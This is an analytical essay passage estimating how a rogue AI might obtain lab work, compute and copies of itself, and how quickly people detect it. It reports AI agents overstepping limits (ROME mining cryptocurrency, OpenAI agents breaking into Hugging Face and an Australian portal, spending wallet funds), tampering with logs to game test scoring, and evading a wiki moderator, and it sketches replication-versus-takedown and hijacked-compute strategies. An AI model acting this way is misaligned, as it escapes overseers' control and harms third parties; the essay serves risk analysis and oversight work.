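The rest of the order would be harder for an AI without a sponsor. A laboratory normally wants a contract with a company or university, someone to pay the invoice, and a description of what any samples contain. It may also want a named scientist to discuss the work with. An AI could probably handle the discussion by email, but it would need a legal identity for the contract, as it would for a bank account. It would not need a delivery address if it wanted only data.

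### AI-directed experiments

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes an early demonstration with Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4. The researchers asked it to carry out two well-known chemical reactions. It looked up suitable conditions online, chose amounts, and wrote code for a machine that dispenses liquids. When it used a command that didn't exist, it read the manual and corrected the code. Both reactions produced the intended products. The researchers supplied the chemicals and equipment and moved the plates between machines by hand.

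In a much larger project, OpenAI and Ginkgo gave GPT-5 the task of lowering the cost of making a protein without living cells. In this method, researchers mix DNA with an extract of broken-up bacteria and other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein that the DNA encodes. The test protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.

Smith and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months, with 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. They say the whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

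The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The older recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams. For the new one,

$422 × 3.04 grams ≈ $1,283 per litre,

so the mixture itself was 23 percent cheaper. The rest of the saving, roughly half, came from its higher output.

Before GPT-5 saw the paper with the older recipe, it had already suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made that recipe successful. It also made few serious mistakes, with fundamentally flawed designs on only two of the 480 plates. In one of these, a unit-conversion error left the wells containing only two sugars.

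#### What people did in the Ginkgo project

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures that the robots followed, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, people found and bought the ones that were for sale. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't.

People also fixed problems with the experiments. In the first round, supposedly identical wells gave results that varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 described this problem in its notes, but staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed them, which reduced the typical variation to 17 percent.

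The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after staff had prepared a better bacterial extract and switched to different DNA. The researchers had also given GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the older recipe. Because these changes came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The $698 figure came from the older paper, not from a side-by-side test, so the better extract may account for some of the 40 percent.

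Even the $422 result came from small tubes that people prepared by hand, because the mixtures get more oxygen in tubes than in the robots' plates. In the plates, the same recipe made a tenth as much protein.

The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the researchers used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, it produced only six in quantities large enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and says that laboratory work still needs experienced operators to handle practical details.

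The project is good evidence that a model can choose and interpret thousands of experiments within a procedure that people have already set up. Yudkowsky's AI would need a new procedure for a product nobody had made before. GPT-5's last three rounds alone took two months, so his AI would also need far more time than his week, unless its designs required much less trial and error.

### Who did the bench work on Anthropic's enzymes?

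In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of an unusual system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked Claude to search a database for interesting new examples of one type of enzyme. In 21 hours, about 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

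That is about 20,000 agent-hours in less than a day, or ten years of full-time work for one person. But the search ran on computers, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that scientists carried out the laboratory experiments. Even after those experiments, nobody knows what the system does, and the research has not been peer reviewed.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. The published evidence isn't enough for outsiders to settle the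 dispute.

The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves for the idea, but people did the bench work whichever side is right. People also produced the databases that Claude searched, which contain DNA collected from the sea, soil and other places. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his team found the molecules associated with the enzymes in data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says its AI found the same data for itself.

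An AI can learn a lot from published experiments, but when it needs a measurement that nobody has made, it has to wait for a laboratory. Anthropic has opened its own laboratory near San Francisco. The Insider reports that the company is using it to study whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement.

### How far instructions get a novice

Yudkowsky's unwitting helper would have to do laboratory work from instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice lets inexperienced people do this. In the study, 153 novices worked on a series of standard biological tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025.

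Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) finished the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show which group was really better. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

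The models could describe the work far better than the novices could do it. Laboratory skill includes noticing that a liquid looks wrong, or handling a delicate sample without contaminating it, which people mostly learn by practice. A model that has only the novice's description may never identify what went wrong.

Newer models are more capable, and nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. A camera would probably help too, since the model could monitor each step instead of waiting for questions. But the researchers gave the novices a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a stranger with a parcel of vials would lack.

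An AI could avoid much of this problem by finding trained people. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Trained assistants could more plausibly do the bench work, but there are fewer of them, and they are harder to fool because they can recognize more of what they are making.

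### What DNA suppliers check

Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the process from a supplier's point of view. The company compares the requested sequence with known pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds a possible match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Companies like his also screen their customers.

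An AI without a sponsor would have no institution to name on an order, but an agent working for a real research company could name the company. That agent could probably order routine DNA as easily as a junior scientist does, and the company would be responsible for the order. Sponsored AI is probably already the more common case, since laboratories use AI to plan work that people then approve and pay for.

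In the United States, screening of DNA orders has been largely voluntary. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose shared screening procedure follows government guidance. A new federal policy covers federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which urges Congress to cover the rest. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

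Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. His company already pays for screening, so requiring every competitor to do the same would help his business as well as the public. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and it is a little unusual for an industry to ask for regulation.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

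### Factories and robots

Manufactured parts are easier to order than experiments. A customer can upload a drawing to a machine shop's website, get a price within minutes and receive simple metal or plastic parts in a week or two. Circuit-board makers work similarly, and many also fit the components. A payment card and a delivery address are often enough for a small order, so an AI with a sponsor's card could do this now.

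The website's software can check whether a machine can cut a part, but not whether the part will fit the rest of the product. Somebody usually has to assemble a prototype, find out what doesn't work and order a corrected version. Each round takes another week or two, however quickly the AI produces the new drawing.

Making thousands of an item takes longer, partly because a mould for plastic parts typically takes several weeks to make. The factory will also want a deposit and someone to approve the first samples, which an AI could pay an inspection company to examine. Goods that cross a border also need an importer, who generally must be a person or company that customs can identify.

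Robots are also on sale, and some cost less than a car. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid robot in 2024 at $16,000 and a lighter model, the R1, in 2025 at $5,900. Both can walk, but neither arrives able to do a job. Somebody has to unpack the robot, connect it to a network, charge it after an hour or two of use, and repair it after falls. Industrial robot arms are more dependable, but the buyer usually hires a specialist firm to bolt them down, fit tools and safety barriers, and program them, which can take months and cost more than the arm.

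Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. NEO, a $20,000 household robot, offers some support for this. When 1X began taking orders for NEO in 2025, the company planned to have employees operate it remotely for chores it couldn't do alone. If a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for that chore, and a sufficiently skilled AI could presumably do it too.

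In 2025, language models were less skilled than people at directing robots. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, they directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter in an office. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can train robot software in simulation, where practice is much faster than in the real world.

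They also think that companies might put AIs in charge of fleets of robots. That would be the easiest route for the AI, because the fleet's owner would already have bought the machines and hired people to charge and repair them. The AI would still depend on those people. If they stopped coming to work, its robots would keep working only until their batteries ran out or they broke down in ways that other robots couldn't fix.

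## How would money or access become computing hardware?

An AI needs computers to run on before it needs robots. Running a large model takes specialised processors that somebody has to buy, power and repair. If an AI could no longer use its developer's machines, it could rent processors, buy them, or take over someone else's. It could also pay another company to run a model for it.

### Buying answers

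The simplest option is to pay a company that runs a model on its own servers and charges for each request. Because the provider does the heavy computing, the agent can keep its program, notes and wallet key on a cheap ordinary server. If the agent copies itself, it copies only the program and notes, and both copies send their requests to the same provider.

An AI without a copy of its own weights can only buy a model's outputs from a provider, which can read its requests, refuse them or close its account. The agent's program could keep its records and switch to a different model, but its abilities, and perhaps its aims, would then come from the new model.

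Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agent that uses one of these open-weight models can move between the companies that offer it, or run it on any adequate machine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers can't fix weaknesses in an open-weight model once other people host it. The report, which covers models up to October 2025, puts the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An agent that lost access to a leading closed model might therefore have a fairly good replacement.

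The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes tests by Palisade Research in which models hosted by a provider had no access to their own weights, so they could copy only Qwen, an open model, instead of themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the target machines were also deliberately vulnerable.

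### What one copy costs

Suppose an AI does have its weights, and they consist of a trillion numbers, or parameters. That is about the size of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights need

10^12 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, of memory.

Nvidia's H200, a processor that many AI data centres use, has 141 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight H200s. Together they have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on.

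EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price, one copy costs

8 × $6.88 × 24 ≈ $1,321 per day.

The $300 that each Bottleneck agent received would pay for about five and a half hours, and Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal would pay for 38 days.

The daily cost of renting eight H200s depends a lot on the supplier. Narahari (2026), writing for a company that rents out processors, found on-demand prices from $3.85 to $10.60 an hour for each processor, or $739 to $2,035 a day for eight. Amazon's cloud division charged $5.97 an hour for each H200 reserved in advance, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, or $1,146 a day for eight. Customers can pay much less if they let the provider take the machine back at short notice, and an AI with copies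 elsewhere might be able to tolerate such interruptions. Vantage's *p5en.48xlarge* lists an eight-H200 machine at $24.90 an hour on those terms, compared with $63.30 on demand.

H200 rental prices also more than doubled between January and October 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives the rise as 143 percent and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160 percent, though both cite data from the firm Ornn. Prices may fall again. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, which would reduce the daily cost to $960.

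The AI could halve the cost by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would let the weights fit on four H200s. This usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

It could also split the rental cost among several agents, because one set of processors can answer many requests at once. If nine agents shared one copy of the weights, each would cost about $147 a day, close to the $150 that an agent cost in the Bottleneck trial. For only one or two agents, buying answers would be much cheaper than renting eight processors. A small operation that wanted to be hard to cut off would therefore have to pay more to rent its own processors, which would make it harder to break even.

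### Whose name is on the account?

Unlike banks, most cloud providers have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities. They check new customers mainly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. A large provider typically asks for a phone number and a payment card, so it indirectly relies on the bank's identity check. It may also review a new account's request before letting it rent the most powerful processors.

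In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. It had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The proposal was a response to foreign hackers and foreign developers of powerful AI, but it would also have affected an AI with no identity to verify.

An agent with a sponsor's cloud account can rent a machine as easily as any programmer can. Some cloud services accept crypto, but an agent without a sponsor would need one that also does few checks on its customers. Qu and colleagues don't show that an agent could rent eight linked H200s this way. Even if it could, the provider would own the machine and could suspend the account.

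### Buying the processors

An AI that owned its hardware would not need a cloud provider. A server with eight H200s costs roughly $300,000, about the same as renting one for 230 days at $1,321 a day, so an AI that expected to run for years would save money by buying one.

The AI would also need somewhere to put the server. According to Narahari, an H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so eight could draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server or its cooling. A data centre operator would house the server for a fee, but would want a contract and a customer it could identify. The seller might also ask about the buyer, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

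A human helper could keep the server in a rented building instead, if the building had enough power. Then no company could suspend the AI's account, but the helper could unplug the server.

### Why hijacked computers are a poor substitute

An AI short of money might break into other people's computers and use their processors. It could easily get more than a terabyte of memory this way, since gaming computers often have graphics processors with 24 or 32 gigabytes each. But it would have trouble getting those processors to work together quickly.

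A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and it has to finish each piece before it can start the next. If the model uses all of its weights each time, its processors have to read through the whole terabyte for every piece. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second. Eight of them, each holding an eighth of the weights, would need

125 gigabytes ÷ 4,800 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.026 seconds.

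Many large models use only some of their weights for each piece, so they can be faster.

Now suppose the AI spreads the same model over hijacked gaming computers with 24 gigabytes each. It needs at least 42 of them. Each computer does its share of the calculation and sends the result over the internet to the next. If each handover takes a twentieth of a second, a single piece of a word takes

42 × 0.05 = 2.1 seconds,

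even if the calculations themselves take no time. That is about 80 times slower. The eight H200s could write an answer of 1,000 pieces in under half a minute, while the gaming computers would need 35 minutes. An agent might need hundreds of such answers to finish one job.

Data centres avoid these delays with fast connections over short distances. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024) lists networking of up to 3,200 gigabits per second for its eight-H200 machines, which is 32,000 times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection. AWS also places the machines close together, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*.

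Home computers are unreliable as well, because their owners switch them off. If each of the 42 has a 99 percent chance of staying on for the next hour, the chance that all of them do is

0.99^42 ≈ 66 percent.

The AI would have to keep spares for every part of the model, which means hijacking more computers and giving more owners a chance to notice.

These calculations don't make the idea impossible. Since 2022, a volunteer project called Petals has shown that people can run a model with 176 billion parameters across ordinary computers on the internet, at about one piece of a word per second. The network can work on several answers at once, so its total output is higher than that speed suggests. A small enough model fits on one gaming computer, so an AI willing to run many weaker models wouldn't need fast links between computers.

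The number of machines the model is spread over also matters. On 3 December 2026, the price-comparison page *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed a machine with eight gaming processors and 384 gigabytes of memory for $3.74 an hour. Three of these could hold the trillion-parameter model for $269 a day, about a fifth of the price of the H200s. The model would run more slowly than on the H200s, but it would need far fewer handovers between machines than with 42 home computers.

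Rental prices may also reflect the value of fast connections between processors. Tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Elon Musk's claim that rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 processors, where network speed matters less, and rising for large, well-connected groups. Musk's company SpaceX rents out large groups, so he has an interest in saying this.

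An agent could get around the problem by breaking into a company's own AI servers, because those processors are already linked. Few companies have such servers, though, and those that do paid a lot for them and will usually notice if they slow down. An agent already running in an AI data centre wouldn't have to break in.

### The ROME case

This happened during the training of ROME, an open-source agent model. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Weixun Wang and others on a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the incident in a section on safety data. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. ROME could call tools and run code in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to limit what it could reach.

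Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for coins. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's records with its own logs, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had run code, and that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

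According to the report, the agent diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another incident, it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Nobody had asked it to do either of these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

The report says the agent acted outside the limits of its sandbox. It doesn't say that the agent wanted money or planned to support itself, though some retellings present this as an AI that escaped to earn money for itself. The report calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is ambiguous because an instrumental action helps with some other goal, while a side effect needn't help with anything. The agent may have been imitating mining commands from its training data, or trying out actions more or less at random. The report doesn't include any of the agent's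 reasoning, so readers can't tell why it acted as it did.

There is also no sign that anyone received money. The team doesn't mention a wallet, an amount mined or a payment, and doesn't say how many processors the agent diverted or for how long. The team was describing its own system, and it published the account without the logs that outsiders would need to check it.

If the report is accurate, ROME is good evidence that an agent can misuse processors without anyone suggesting it. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could obtain them, because Alibaba had supplied the machines and put the agent on them, and the agent changed only what they were used for.

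Mining cryptocurrency would also be a wasteful way to turn processors into money. It suits hijacked machines because each can work alone, and it requires no customers. But Ethereum, which had been the main source of income for miners with graphics processors, stopped using mining in 2022. A graphics processor now probably earns a dollar or two a day at most from mining, whereas an H200 rents for about $165 a day. An AI that controlled an H200 would earn more by running a model on it, provided it could find paid work for the model.

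### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself to new machines and stay there. The tests cover obtaining weights and computing power, getting a copy running, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a customer identity check and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

According to AISI, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the same 11. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at starting a copy of themselves and keeping access to the machine it ran on. In an earlier round, models also struggled with identity checks.

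A model with a 60 percent average could replicate much less than 60 percent of the time, because it would have to succeed at every stage. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only 13 percent of the time.

The tests were also easier than the real world. AISI ran them in a sandbox and used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. A simulated provider doesn't have a fraud team that later reviews suspicious accounts. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to without being asked. At the time, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own.

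AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide reassurance. If a model can't do the separate tasks, it probably can't replicate, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Scores are above 60 percent on half of the tests, so that reassurance is already weaker than in 2023. The published scores cover models up to the third quarter of 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

### Starting copies faster than others shut them down

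An AI with one copy on one rented machine depends on whoever owns that machine. Qu and colleagues argue that it could avoid this by treating each machine as disposable. It would rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them, and continue there if somebody shut down the old ones. They state the condition for this to work as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

The left side is the rate at which new copies start running. The right side is the takedown rate, the number of running copies that others shut down per unit of time.

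Suppose ten copies of an AI are running. Each starts a new copy every ten days on average and has a 5 percent chance of being shut down on any given day. The group starts one copy a day and loses one every two days, so it grows by about 5 percent a day and doubles in about two weeks. If the daily chance of a shutdown rises to 15 percent, the group halves in about two weeks.

Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival, because a small group can be unlucky. In the growing example, a single copy would have a 50 percent chance of eventually dying out along with all its descendants. For ten copies, the chance that every line died out would be about 1 in 1,000, but only if their fates were independent. They wouldn't be if all ten used the same cloud provider or the same stolen password.

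Sharing money creates a similar weakness. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which each copy has its own wallet and another in which all the copies share one with the developer who launched them. They expect developers to prefer some form of sharing at first, because developers can then take a cut of the profits. But if all the money is in one shared wallet, the developer can empty it and leave the copies unable to pay their rent.

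Growth is also expensive. If a new copy takes ten days to start earning, somebody first has to pay about $13,200 in rent. For each copy to start another every ten days, it would have to earn twice its rent, or about $2,640 a day. At the average of $96 per project from the freelance example, the agents sharing that copy would together have to attempt about 28 projects a day. A much smaller model would make this easier but would probably earn less.

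Nobody has measured either rate for a real self-replicating AI, so we don't know whether one could meet the condition. Qu and colleagues think that control by cloud providers and governments would make such agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread across companies and countries. They are probably right that no single cloud provider could shut down every copy. But the providers wouldn't have to find every copy at once, because a group that loses copies faster than it replaces them will eventually disappear. An agent that buys all its answers from one company is even more vulnerable, since that company can stop every copy by closing its accounts.

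## Who would notice, and how soon?

A company can close a rogue agent's accounts only if somebody has noticed the agent and worked out which accounts it uses. Four separate events have to happen:

- An alert: a monitoring program, a bank's fraud system or an annoyed stranger flags something unusual.
- Recognition: someone realizes that an AI agent is responsible, and not a human criminal or a faulty program.
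- Identification: someone works out which agent it is, who runs it and where.
- An effective response: someone with the power to stop the agent does so, or takes back what it gained.

A step in the old argument counts as detected only if all of this happens in time, so

t_alert + t_recognition + t_identification + t_response < t_gain,

where t_gain is how long the AI needs to put its gains out of reach. For a smart contract robbery, t_gain may be a few seconds, and nobody can respond that fast. An agent that needs months to build a business gives other people months to notice it.

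Service providers can slow an agent without recognizing or identifying it, as email providers did with the Bottleneck agents. But that kind of response only blocks an account and leaves the agent free to open another.

### Four incidents from 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI companies' own agents reached outside computers that they had no permission to use. In these four, the agents belonged to OpenAI:

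| Target | What agents did | First notice | Traced to OpenAI's agents | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German programming wiki | Made over 15,000 edits, starting in May | By June, when a moderator was deleting pages | By late August | Early September | Deletions in June, which agents worked around |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Retrieved non-public files on 18 June | By 12 August, in OpenAI's review of old runs | In the same review | 10 September to the agency, late September to the public | Agency at work on repairs by 14 September |
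| A cryptocurrency wallet | Made an unauthorized payment on 26 June | September | September | October | General tightening of OpenAI's controls |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | Broke into its systems on 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Containment from 20 July, main model shut down on 25 July |

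The fastest of these was Hugging Face, where it took a week after the break-in ended to discover who was behind it. The slowest took months, although OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing.

### How an alert can fail to stop anything

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, lists several earlier warnings. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability on a network that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it almost at once to agents taking the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

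That decision looks bad in hindsight. It was probably easier to make because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so what the agents did to trigger the alert seemed to be part of the test.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared server. This time the staff found that agents had taken control of the server. They switched it off, cancelled the agents' passwords and closed the flaws they had found. But the managers in charge of incident response didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents found another way onto the internet.

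The response dealt with the server but left the agents running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Containment came on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting in May.

By then, containment took a lot of work. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used access codes left by earlier agents to regain control, so shutting down the first model would not have been enough. OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, but it found one more version on 29 July.

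OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. The agents ran without that monitoring because the test was meant to measure what they could do with fewer safeguards. The claim is plausible, but it is easy for a company to make once it already knows about the activity.

AISI did better with the agent that tried to plant malware in an open-source project, stopping it after about three days. At both OpenAI and AISI, the people who got the alert could also switch off the machines. A bank or website that spotted an outside agent could only close an account.

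### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the break-in before it knew who was responsible. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. At that point, neither company knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on its own network, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those passwords after finding that an attacker had them. Hugging Face had also seen the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

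The identification depended on comparing two sets of records held by different companies. It took only a day once the records were compared, but it might have taken much longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI. Similarly, investigators can trace stolen crypto for months without learning who holds the private key.

Outsiders had to do more to detect and respond to the agents on the German wiki. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays a Reuters report that agents used the site to exchange tips on completing tasks and avoiding restrictions. A moderator started deleting their pages in June. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and suggested a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

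The moderator had noticed a problem and begun to respond about two months before two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, worked out what it was. The researchers found the pages in late August while looking for unauthorized agents. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a username like "OpenAIResearcher". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers' server logs also showed traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service and visits from OpenAI's network addresses.

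Reuters and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) both report that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. The company disputes that it was a hacking attempt. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and written about it in research publications. An incident classed as research goes to people who want to understand the model, and they may have no procedure for telling a wiki's owner.

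### The 84 days before Australia heard

The Medicare portal is a public website with statistics about Australia's health insurance scheme. While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent got around the portal's access controls and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. It dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They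 confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

Counting from 18 June, the delays were roughly

55 days to discovery + 29 days to notification + 5 days to confirmation = 89 days.

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator found out another four days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible Australian minister admitted the agency checked the inbox only once a day and received many hoaxes.

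More than half of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. Logs record actions immediately, but there are billions of runs, and people can read only a tiny share of them. The rest stay unread until someone decides what to search for. Even an alert that arrives quickly can be misread, as Alibaba's team at first misread the firewall's alerts about ROME.

Records that nobody has read sometimes contain something close to a confession. The agent that spent someone else's test currency wrote down its doubts about whether it had permission, then decided the funds were "effectively abandoned", according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page. Most had happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later.

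### What the known cases leave out

Only discovered incidents can appear in a table, so these cases may be a poor guide to those nobody found. OpenAI could search its old runs because the agents ran on its machines. If someone ran an open-weight model on a rented server, no developer would have logs to search. The server's owner and the companies the model contacted might each have part of the record.

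Recent incidents are also more likely to be missing. Suppose that each incident has a 25 percent chance of discovery in any given month. The share discovered after m months is

1 − 0.75^m,

which is 25 percent after one month and 82 percent after six. An October list would then contain most of the incidents from April but only a quarter of those from September, even if agents had misbehaved equally often in both months. The small number of late-summer incidents on OpenAI's page may reflect better controls, slow discovery or both.

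The agents in these cases mostly weren't trying to gather resources. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as a by-product of agents trying to solve the test they had been given. An agent that wanted money and independence would have more reason to avoid detection, so it might take even longer to find.

Some of the agents did try to hide what they were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that some tried to tamper with logs. They did this to make the test's scoring program accept cheating, but hiding from the police would take much the same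 skill. Agents on the German wiki also discussed avoiding detection.

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 (57 percent) involved elements of both overreach and deception. The share among all cases, including those nobody found, could be higher or lower, because successful deception would keep some cases off the list, while obvious deception might make others more likely to be reported.

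A resource-gathering AI may be easier to notice than these agents, which copied files that the owners still had. People notice missing money sooner, and the agents in Bottleneck's trial drew complaints within days by sending invoices to strangers. An AI that earned its money honestly would avoid this problem but have fewer ways to earn it.

### Why more alarms may not help

Using software to read all the logs and flag anything suspicious is difficult because almost everyone it examines is innocent.

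Suppose a payment company has a million accounts, and rogue agents control ten of them. A detector catches 99 percent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 rogue accounts, and
0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 innocent ones.

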